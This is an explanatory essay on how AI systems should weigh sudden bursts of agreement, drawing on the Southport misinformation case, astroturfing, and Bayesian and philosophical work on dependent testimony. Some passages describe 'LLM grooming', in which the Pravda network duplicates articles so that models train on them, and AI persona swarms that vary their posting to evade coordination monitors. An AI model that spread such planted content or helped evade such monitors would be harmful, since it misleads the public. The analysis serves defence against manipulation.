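# Should AI systems treat the sudden appearance of agreement as a warning sign?

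## What sudden agreement is and what can cause it

A burst of agreement occurs when many sources make a claim within a short time that few or none made before. AI systems encounter this when they search the web, when developers train them on newly collected text, and when they combine reports from other AI agents. Agreement is normally a reason to believe a claim, but many sources can trace back to one document or one organiser. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often has little evidence of this beyond the text itself. The question is whether sudden agreement should make such a system more careful, and if so, how much.

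On Monday 29 July 2024 a knife attacker killed three girls in Southport, in northwest England. Suppose that on Tuesday morning someone asked a chatbot with web search who the attacker was. Two bursts of agreement were under way, a true one about the attack itself and a false one about the suspect's name. BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions* dates the false name's appearance on X to 16:49 on Monday, five hours after the attack. About an hour later an outlet calling itself Channel3 Now posted an article containing the name. The post had close to two million views before it was deleted, according to The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots*. Its caption claimed that the police had confirmed the name, AAP's *Southport stabbing falsehoods spread on social media* reported. The police had not confirmed it,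 but they did not call it false until midday on Tuesday. By 3pm that day the false name had over 30,000 mentions on X from more than 18,000 accounts, according to *From rumours to riots* by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation.

So the chatbot would have found thousands of posts, a news-like article that cited the police, and no official denial. The two bursts differed in where the reports came from. Timing alone would not have distinguished them, because both had appeared from nothing within hours. Breadth would not have distinguished them either, because 18,000 accounts with fewer than two mentions each is a wide spread of voices.

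### What can produce a burst

The attack illustrates the simplest cause, a public event that many people see. Witnesses, police, hospitals and reporters each learn of it directly, so their accounts agree on the main facts but differ in wording, vantage point and small mistakes. Later accounts keep adding new details. The reports are independent in the sense that, given whether the claim is true, an error in one is unrelated to an error in another.

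The false name is an example of copying, which shared mistakes can reveal. Two people may name the right suspect independently, but thousands of people would not arrive at the same wrong name by chance, so their reports must trace back to a single document, witness or instruction. Copies also tend to refer to an early post without adding anything to it. This can happen without a plot, and many of the 18,000 account holders may well have believed what they passed on.

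In an information cascade, people decide one after another, each weighing some private evidence alongside earlier people's choices, without seeing the evidence behind those choices. Suppose each person's private evidence points to the right answer two times in three. The first two people's evidence favours A, so both pick A. The third person's evidence favours B, but the earlier choices suggest two pieces of evidence for A, which outweigh her one for B, so she picks A too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and from then on the choices carry no new information. (If the second person's evidence conflicts with the first choice, we assume he follows his own evidence; the two choices cancel and the process starts again.) With these numbers, one crowd in five ends up unanimous for the wrong answer. Even when a thousand people agree, their agreement is only as strong as the private evidence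 of two. One sign of a cascade is a run of late joiners who cite the number or standing of earlier ones and offer no grounds of their own. A single solid piece of public evidence can reverse a cascade.

Sudden agreement can come from people revealing views they have hidden for years. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's preferences under perceived public pressure. When the pressure drops, people say what they had hidden, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. A view that looked rare can look near-universal within days, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. Factual testimony can follow the same pattern, for instance when a dozen employees accuse a powerful manager of bullying in the same week. The timing resembles that of a campaign, but the speakers have long histories under their own names, their accounts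 contain details that predate the burst, and anonymous surveys may have picked up the view earlier. An AI system that treated suddenness as proof of manipulation would be badly wrong in such cases, because the earlier silence was the misleading evidence.

The remaining possible cause is astroturfing, an organised campaign presented as spontaneous public support. A recent alleged case comes from Southern California, where the board of the regional air quality regulator rejected rules to phase out gas-powered appliances in June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. A spokesperson for the regulator called the number unusually high, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, attributed the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform.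 Planning Magazine says more cautiously that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails, and gives the board's vote as 7–5. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), an account from the side that wants a prosecution, reports that the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing of it.

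Three denials suggest that some of the messages were forged, but they don't show how many. A resident who lets software write a letter she agrees with still opposes the rule. What a burst of letters is evidence of therefore matters as much as who organised it. Twenty thousand letters like hers would be fair evidence that many people oppose the rule, but almost no evidence for any factual claim the letters share, because the software supplied the claim.

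Public consultations seem to be an attractive target. Sarwar's *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (2026) reported what researchers call the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. Other campaigns build whole news outlets. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) described at least 51 locally branded news sites from a network that Democratic operatives had set up. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* used advertising disclosures to trace at least six sites to One Nation, a conservative group. One of the six carried an article dated January 2026, but its domain was not registered until 20 March. Such campaigns leave traces in ownership, payment and registration records, which are not part of an article's text.

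### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook popularised a narrower term, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", for campaigns that hide how they are run. Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, briefly explained the term after a series of takedowns that year. The next month, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) described networks of accounts that misled others about who they were and what they were doing, and stressed that Facebook removed them for their behaviour, not for what they posted. The definition has since changed. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined the term as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops the condition about public debate and requires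 false identities plus "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic."

None of these versions requires the message to be false. A hidden network can push a true claim, just as named volunteers can openly push a false one. There is also no sharp boundary. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argues that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree." For an AI system that reads the open web, it is more useful to define the term more broadly than Meta does, as accounts or sites that work together while hiding who they are or that they are connected. Sites should be included because, according to Facebook's own report, at least seven of the 17 networks it removed in December 2020 ran pages posing as news outlets, and some kept their content on outside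 websites and used social media to amplify it. A search engine can index those websites regardless of what Facebook removes.

### Where an AI system meets a burst

Chatbots with web search typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the model answers from them. A burst of agreeing pages can fill the fetched results. The pages often come with dates and site names, which give the model something to check, but it may still answer wrongly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that multiple models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims then circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them.

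The second route is through training text. Most of the information about a burst's timing is lost here, because ten thousand copies of a story are scattered among billions of other documents, with little to show that they all appeared in one week. Planting text for language models to train on is called "LLM grooming". In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit. They infer that the articles are intended mainly for the software that collects text for language models.

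A case from Armenia shows how hard it is to tell the two routes apart afterwards. In March 2026, doctored videos of Western rock stars criticising the prime minister spread on social media, and fact-checkers debunked them. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, and 11 of 24 answers were a confident yes (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026). This is consistent with the videos having a lasting effect. But one of the answers named a different musician, and the fact-checkers could find no such criticism from that musician either, so the chatbots may simply have made up at least some of their false answers.

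In the third setting, one AI agent collects reports from several others. If five agents return the same claim within a minute, the timing is uninformative because the coordinating agent asked them all at once. Their agreement may also be weak evidence for the claim, since the five may run on the same underlying model, with the same blind spots, or may all have read the same page.

### Two readings of the question

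Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, makes the question exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

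Take a claim with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A certain kind of website would carry the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Three such sites now publish the claim within an hour. The right conclusion depends on how that came about (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| How the three reports arose | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
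|---|---|---|---|
| Each site found out for itself | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 to 4 | 67% |
| Two sites copied the other one | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Unknown, but false claims produce bursts like this twice as often as true ones | 1/2 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Being suspicious of sudden agreement can mean either discounting it or treating it as a warning sign. Discounting it means giving the agreeing reports less weight than independent ones would get. A full discount, as in the move from 67% to 33%, gives copies no weight, however many turn up, but still counts the original report. (Partly dependent reports fall in between and need their own formulas.) A warning sign makes the claim less likely than it was before anyone reported it, as in the drop from 20% to 11%. In a weaker sense, a warning sign is a reason to check before changing belief at all.

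Discounting sudden agreement requires only that sources copy one another, which they plainly do. Treating it as evidence against the claim requires a much stronger premise, that bursts of this kind accompany false claims more often than true ones. That premise fails for the claim "there has been an attack in Southport", since a real attack in a town produces exactly such a burst.

Established news outlets were not printing the suspect's name, but a model would have had little reason to hold that against the claim. The suspect was 17, and UK law bars publishing the name of a minor in his position until proceedings end. Law-abiding outlets would have kept silent whether the name was right or wrong, so their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The caption's claim that police had confirmed the name was stronger evidence against it, because the police were unlikely to confirm a name that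 nobody could lawfully print. The posts also said that the suspect had arrived by boat the year before, but on Monday night the police had said that he was born in Cardiff. That one statement outweighed the 18,000 accounts because the police had their own access to the facts.

### Synthetic consensus and the proposal to detect it

Schroeder and colleagues expect organised campaigns to become cheaper and harder to recognise. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to the responses they get with little human oversight. Swarms can produce synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement that AI-run personas or sites create. A swarm can plant a story in communities that have little to do with one another, making it look as if people who normally disagree have separately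 come to the same view. This undermines the independence that makes agreement worth something. Schroeder and colleagues note that the "wisdom of crowds", in which pooled judgments beat those of experts, depends on that independence.

Their first line of defence is to monitor live traffic constantly for statistically anomalous patterns of coordination, with public audits of the monitors. This is appealing because nobody has to decide which claims are true. They concede that genuine grassroots activity also often comes in bursts, and that operators can train swarms to imitate its statistics, including by posting at irregular times to defeat detectors of synchronised accounts.

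The article is a policy argument published in the Policy Forum section of *Science*. It reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how often such a monitor would flag a real movement. It describes the harms as conditional. The main historical case it cites is weak evidence of persuasion. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes this partly to the limits of human operators. That may be right, but the implication that an operation without those limits would persuade more people is still a forecast.

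Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, a popular summary of the proposal, describes the aim as "detecting statistically unlikely consensus", but the original article proposes detecting unlikely *coordination*. An AI system that followed the summary would risk distrusting true reports, because almost any major news event produces agreement that would have been very unlikely the day before. Chatbots have already dismissed some real events as false. Detecting coordination requires signs that accounts are acting together more than a shared event would explain, and a model with only a page of search results can observe few of those signs.

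## How much agreement is worth when sources are not independent

Most real bursts of agreement fall somewhere between fully independent reports and exact copies. Placing a burst on that scale requires judging both how far to trust each source and how closely the sources' errors are related, which are easy to confuse.

### Trusting one speaker and trusting many

Philosophers of testimony disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe even a single speaker. Reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, such as a record of being right, and that these reasons must ultimately rest on something other than testimony. Their opponents, who look back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe what people tell her by default, until she has a reason to doubt it. Their main argument is that nobody could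 do all the checking that reductionists seem to ask for. A child, for example, learns her birthday and the shape of the earth from people whose records she has never examined. Critics of the default mainly object that it licenses gullibility, since even a complete stranger's word would count for something.

On the view that every source deserves some trust by default, the 18,000 accounts that spread the false name after the Southport attack carry enormous weight until somebody gives a reason to doubt them. A strict reductionist would give them almost none, because a reader knows nothing about the record of most of those accounts. But neither view settles how to combine sources. A reader can have excellent reasons to trust each of ten newspapers and still be wrong to treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence, if all ten printed the same agency report.

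The philosopher John Pollock suggested to his colleague Alvin Goldman that we could extend the default to independence as well, because we may treat factors we know nothing about as irrelevant until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed. Two people who work on the same subject have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other, so not knowing of a link is a poor reason to assume there isn't one. Goldman seems clearly right about reports on the web. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites an analysis of blogs that deny climate change, which found that more than 80% of them relied on a single self-described polar bear expert who had never done any relevant research.

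### Does a follower add anything?

Goldman's own argument about numbers, published in 2001, uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose X has asserted a claim and the hearer has already taken that into account. If Y now asserts it too, the hearer should multiply her odds by

P(Y agrees, given that X asserted the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserted the claim and it is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of every other blind follower of X. Even if Y repeats only 80% of what X says, regardless of whether it is true, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong, perhaps because she saw the event herself or checked X's reasons for flaws. A small group of people who found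 out separately can therefore outweigh a much larger group of followers.

Goldman proposed a general principle that once a hearer has counted one of several totally dependent opinions, the others should not change her view at all. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), denies that the principle is true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, that the examples meant to make the principle plausible are unconvincing, and that this affects how we should think about rumours.

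Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) sets out her argument and answers it. Its main example is an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic question. On Lackey's view, if Chad gave any thought to whether he should copy, an onlooker learns something from his agreement, whether he checked Beth's working or only satisfied himself that she is good at logic. If he copied without thinking, his method was irrational and he was never Beth's intellectual equal, so we can dismiss his opinion without needing a principle about dependence.

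Barnett thinks we still need such a principle, and his best case for it involves no copying. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions say a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. Everyone is rational, and the strut-watchers may never have met. Yet an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Barnett concludes that the relevant kind of dependence is predictive rather than causal. If an informed onlooker could have been certain in advance that the second person would agree with the first, the second opinion adds no weight.

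In the exam example, someone who checks the answers he copies adds some evidence, though less than an independent witness would. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad copies blindly, confidence stays at 83%. If he is equally good and works alone, their agreement raises it to 96%. If he copies but catches and corrects half of Beth's mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong, so their agreement raises confidence to 91%. Goldman's ratio gives the same result, and Goldman himself allowed that a critical follower adds weight. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call such a follower "dependent".

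A newspaper that reprints everything an agency sends out adds no evidence that a particular story is true by printing it. If its editors first make calls to check the stories and drop a third of them, printing a story is evidence that it is true, provided that they mostly drop the false ones. The newspaper's general confidence in the agency is also some evidence, but a reader who already knew of that confidence learns nothing new from it when the next story appears.

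Barnett also notes that a copier may not always match the source, which matters for detecting copies. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but his opinion adds no evidence for anyone who has seen Beth's. Occasional random deviations don't make a follower an independent source. For the same reason, AI personas that vary their tone and wording would make a burst of agreement more varied without adding evidence.

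### Partial dependence in numbers

For numerical reports, a short formula gives the value of partly dependent agreement. Suppose k people estimate the size of a crowd. Each is off by a normally distributed amount with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. If the errors were independent, the variance of the average estimate would be σ²/k. With correlated errors it is

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

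because averaging does not cancel whatever the errors have in common. Setting this equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent estimates, gives the effective number of reports:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. However large k becomes, n never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 10 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth | 1,000 reports are worth | Ceiling |
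|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

A thousand reports are worth less than ten independent ones if r, the correlation between their errors, is even 0.1. Similar reports don't necessarily have correlated errors. Two excellent estimators will report nearly the same number because both are close to the truth, and that is no reason to discount them.

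*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact when the errors are normal, have equal variance and are equally correlated in every pair. Bursts on the web tend to break the last condition badly, since they usually contain clusters of near-copies along with a few separate reports. Take 98 exact copies of one estimate plus two independent estimates of the same quality. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.96, so the formula gives an effective number of 1.04, but the right answer is 3. The formula describes a plain average of all 100 reports, in which the copies outweigh the two independent estimates. A reader who knows which reports are copies should merge them before combining the estimates.

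Yes-or-no claims need a slightly different calculation. If each report is right 65% of the time and the claim starts at even odds, one report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Six independent agreeing reports have a ratio of 1.86 to the sixth power, about 41, which makes the probability that the claim is true 0.976. If the six are exact copies of two independent sources, the ratio is only 1.86 squared, about 3.4, and the probability is 0.775. The chance that the claim is false is therefore about one in 40 in the first case and more than one in five in the second.

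Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much agreement is worth when reports are partly dependent. In their model, two independent sources each give a yes or a no to their own three reporters, who sometimes pass it on incorrectly. They fix each report's accuracy at 65% and vary how strongly errors correlate among reporters who share a source. The last column below applies their weights to the case where all six reports agree and the claim started at even odds.

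| Correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports from one source are worth | Probability after all six agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 independent reports | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.775 |

Counting each source once is exactly right only for perfect copies. At a correlation of 0.3, this rule throws away a good deal of information, because several imperfect reports help a reader reconstruct what the source said. In that row of the table, the source is right about 75% of the time and each reporter garbles its answer about 20% of the time. Three agreeing reporters leave little doubt about what the source said, and on their own they bring the probability that the claim is true to 74%. More reporters could never raise it above 75%, because they can only reveal what the source said.

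### When everyone reads the same evidence

The value of agreement is also limited among people who think for themselves. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' errors are independent. With 101 such jurors, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

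Franz Dietrich and Christian List pointed out in 2004 that real jurors learn about the crime only from shared testimony and exhibits, which can mislead even a perfectly competent juror. In their model, the truth influences the votes only through this shared evidence, and, as Bara notes, the guarantee that a large jury will almost certainly be right can then fail. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points the wrong way in one case in ten, and each of 101 jurors reads it correctly 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 88% of the time, and no jury of any size could exceed 90%. Even an infinite jury might therefore be unable to establish guilt, depending on how much certainty "beyond reasonable doubt" requires.

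So the members of a group can be independent about one claim but not about another. If a thousand analysts separately study a leaked memo and agree that it describes a fraud, their agreement is strong evidence that it does, but very weak evidence that the memo is genuine, unless some of them checked that. Bara also shows that the ceiling drops further when readers tend to misread in the same way, as AI agents built on the same model may.

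### Judging independence by who agrees

An outsider seldom knows how correlated sources' errors are, or how often their shared evidence misleads. In 2003 the philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed looking instead at the people who agree. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* sets out Tucker's three conditions for treating shared knowledge as the best explanation of a consensus. The agreement must be uncoerced, the group must be large enough to make a coincidence unlikely, and it must be "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members share no interest, ideology or relationship of power that would explain the agreement instead. The reasoning resembles that of a controlled experiment, since bias is a poor explanation of agreement among people who differ in every respect that might have biased them.

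In *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, the blogger Godfrey (2025) quotes some examples from a later book by Tucker. People of many religions and of none accept evolution, whereas creationists are almost all biblical fundamentalists of one kind. Four scientists who agree may be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks hundreds of people spread across different places, institutions and professions are usually enough.

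Barnett shows mathematically that agreement between sources that tend to make different mistakes can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources. In his extreme case, two people are each right five times in six but never wrong together, so whenever they agree they must be right. A milder example is a party's own newspaper and its fiercest critic both reporting that the party lost a vote. The report is probably true, because their biases would push them in opposite directions.

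Miriam Solomon and Boaz Miller object that a varied group can reach agreement through a combination of unrelated influences. Miller's example is that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and he thinks this agreement doesn't make their view more credible. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014. Miller would still require social variety, but he would also require, among other things, that the consensus appear to rest on several kinds of evidence. He doesn't think varied evidence is enough without social variety. If epidemiological, animal and laboratory studies all found passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies had paid for all of them, we should still be suspicious.

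Tucker's conditions fit a scientific consensus that formed over decades better than a burst of agreement that formed overnight. Hundreds of people in different countries and professions can read the same post in the morning and repeat it by noon. They would be numerous, varied and uncoerced, but their agreement might still be worth only one report. For a burst, it makes more sense to look for variety only among the people who had their own access to the facts.

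### What people do with repeated reports

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people make these discounts. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested this with participants who knew exactly how the repetition arose. They estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals and earned more the closer they came. In one round the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. A control group saw those four numbers. Another group saw the 12 directly, but the other three signals came through intermediaries, who each averaged one signal with the 12. This group therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover each original signal by doubling the intermediary's number and subtracting 12. Averaging the four numbers on the screen would instead give 9.88, because it counts the 12 several times.

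Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the repetition and 1 means none. The appendix to their published article reports a median score of 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averaged reports, against 0.05 among 47 controls. Tripling the payments barely changed the median for people who saw averaged reports (0.65). People did not improve over ten rounds either, although they received no feedback between rounds. Scores also differed widely between people. Using a model with two types of participant, the researchers estimated that 17% were close to a full correction and the other 83% were at around 0.8.

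Markets didn't correct the mistake. In a version where 144 people per condition received these signals and then traded an asset worth the unknown number, the median score was 0.69. Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, an earlier version under the same title, reports that prices overshot in the direction of the repeated signal, even though traders learned the true value after every round. It also describes a more natural test in which people read newspaper articles about two overlapping forecasts of German economic growth. Many of them double-counted too.

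Most participants could do the arithmetic. When the researchers reduced the number of signals, the median score fell to zero, though individual scores still varied widely. Drawing people's attention to the underlying signals also had a large effect. So the main difficulty seems to be noticing that there is something to correct, at least in moderately complex situations.

Yousif and colleagues used text instead of numbers. In each of five experiments, they split 240 American adults evenly between three conditions. In the first experiment, one group read four mock news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. The third group read only one article on each side. The table shows how much more confident the first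 two groups were than the third, on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| 3. Participants identify the sources before judging | +14 | +11 |
| 4. Only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
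| 5. A bear sighting at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. Forgetting cannot explain this, because participants were good at identifying the sources they had read. A general belief that repetition is as good as separate sources cannot explain it either. Before the fourth experiment, half the participants said articles with separate sources were more believable, and even they did not clearly act on this belief.

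People may still discount repetition somewhat. A comparison between groups of about 80 can easily miss a modest difference, and the one in the fourth experiment had only about 80 people in total. In the third experiment, a partial discount appeared once the researchers removed the most extreme answers. People also have a sensible reason not to discount repetition fully. If four journalists all chose to quote the same economist, she may be the best one to ask, which is Lackey's point about vetted sources. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to weaken this explanation, but they accept that readers may have seen the students as a filter too.

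By contrast, readers gave repetition little weight in the bear sighting, where four articles relied on one student who claimed to have seen the bear. A reporter who wasn't there clearly can't add to what the student saw, but it is much harder to tell who has independent evidence about the future of Japan's economy. In a 2022 reply to the original study, Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes argued that the illusion arises when readers can't tell whether the experts have separate evidence. Four economists who all rely on the same government statistics may not be worth much more than one, so giving the four and the one similar weight could be partly reasonable. When the researchers made it clear that the sources had separate data, participants were better at distinguishing corroboration from repetition.

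## When a sudden burst should lower belief

Discounting copies can shrink a burst of agreement to the weight of a single report, but even a single report is usually some evidence for the claim. For belief to end up lower than it started, the whole burst needs a likelihood ratio below 1, which means that

P(burst, if the claim is true) < P(burst, if the claim is false)

A sudden burst of agreement should lower belief in a claim only if the burst is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. A burst can be very improbable in both cases, so its improbability alone is not evidence against the claim.

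### Would the truth have produced agreement now?

Two examples with invented numbers show how differently a sudden burst of agreement can affect belief. In the first, thousands of accounts report a large explosion in a city this afternoon. A real explosion would almost certainly set off such a burst, say with probability 0.95. Without one, a hoax or misunderstanding might produce the same burst on a given day with probability 0.001. The burst is therefore 950 times as likely if there was an explosion as if there wasn't. If anything, 0.001 is too high, since it implies a false burst of this size about the same city roughly every three years.

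In the second case, many accounts start saying this week that a familiar vitamin prevents a certain disease. Nobody has published a new trial or found other relevant evidence. If the claim is true, it was also true last year, so its truth doesn't explain why people are agreeing about it now. Suppose the burst had a probability of 0.01 if the vitamin works and 0.03 if it doesn't, because sellers of a useless remedy have more need to fake enthusiasm. The likelihood ratio is one third, so a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance should now give it about 8%.

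| Claim | Burst if true | Burst if false | Ratio if the burst comes | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion today | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 0.05 |
| Old medical claim | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

The test is therefore whether the claim, if true, would have produced agreement now. If a new trial of the vitamin had been published the day before, the burst would have an ordinary explanation. The reader should then judge the trial itself, since the thousands of posts about it add little evidence.

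The last column is a consistency check. If a burst is more likely when a claim is false, then no burst must be more likely when the claim is true. Whatever the numbers, an AI system would be making a mistake if it lowered its belief in the vitamin claim both when there was a burst and when there wasn't. In this example, a week without a burst should raise that belief very slightly.

It is also easy to confuse two comparisons, one with slow agreement and one with no agreement at all. The ratio for a burst splits into two factors:

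ratio for the burst = ratio for the agreement × ratio for its suddenness

The second factor compares how often such agreement arrives suddenly when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose the agreement alone has a ratio of 8, and agreement on false claims is four times as likely to be sudden as agreement on true ones. The burst has a ratio of 8 × 1/4 = 2. The reader should therefore trust this agreement less than agreement that built up over years, but she should still believe the claim more than she did before anyone reported it.

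### Agreement that is too good to be true

A long run of agreement can be weaker evidence than a short one even if nobody is trying to deceive. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for processes that have a small chance of failing unnoticed. In its simplest example, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element that marks British clay. The test is positive 70% of the time for British pots and 30% of the time for Italian ones. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Starting from even odds, confidence that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive results in a row. Further positive results then lower it towards 50%. An ordinary British pot would fail the test now and then, so a very long unbroken run suggests that the maker added the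 element, and such pots are as likely to be Italian as British.

Some rounder numbers, again invented, make the mechanism easier to follow. Each witness says yes 90% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, independently of the others. There is also a 1% chance that something has gone wrong and every witness will say yes regardless. If n witnesses all say yes, the likelihood ratio is

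(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01)

| Unanimous witnesses | Ratio if failure were impossible | Ratio with a 1% chance of failure | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 99% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 97% |
| 20 | over 10¹⁹ | 13 | 93% |
| 50 | over 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 | 60% |

After the first few witnesses, the bottom of the fraction stays at about 0.01, because practically nothing except a failure could make so many people agree on a falsehood. The top keeps shrinking towards 0.01 as well, because working witnesses rarely all say yes in large groups, even if the claim is true. Twenty would do so only 12% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time. So the ratio falls towards 1.

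The likelihood ratio never falls below 1, because 0.9ⁿ is always larger than 0.1ⁿ, so the reader never ends up less confident than she was before the first witness spoke. Hidden failure therefore only weakens the evidence, though it does so more than copying does. Fifty unanimous witnesses can count for less than one witness under hidden failure, whereas the effective number of reports from the previous section never drops below one when errors are merely correlated.

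Gunn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness has a 52% chance of picking out a guilty suspect and about a 13% chance of picking out an innocent one. They also assumed that a badly run line-up leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are bad, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three. The model simplifies by treating each line-up as either sound or badly biased for every witness. They suspect that the failure rates they assumed are, if anything, too low.

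Their historical example is the Sanhedrin, the court of ancient Jewish law, which acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty. Capital cases normally had 23 judges. In the model, a judge votes to convict a guilty defendant 75% of the time and an innocent one 14% of the time, but biased proceedings raise both rates to 95%. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely and the chance of bias is 1%, 21 votes to convict make guilt about 95% likely. That probability falls to 79% with 22 votes and 59% with all 23. A couple of dissenters make the verdict more credible because they are evidence that the judges were able to disagree. These figures are only rough, since real judges talk to one another.

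A few dissenting posts in a burst could be reassuring for the same reason, but only if a campaign's organiser would not have thought to write them. Unanimity is also less informative online than in a court, which asks every witness. People who doubt a rumour often post nothing, so a search for it mostly finds those who believe it.

### Do campaigns favour falsehoods?

In the pot example, the unusual makers were equally common in Britain and Italy. Gunn and colleagues also considered what happens if they were not. If 80% of the doctored pots are British, a long run of positive results leaves confidence at 80% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, if 80% of them were Italian it would end at 20%, and a test for British clay that kept coming back positive would eventually be evidence for Italy. What matters in the limit is

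P(failure, if the claim is true) ÷ P(failure, if the claim is false)

An organised campaign is a hidden failure of this sort, because it produces agreement whether or not the claim is true. The possibility of a campaign makes a burst a warning sign only if campaigns back false claims more often than true ones.

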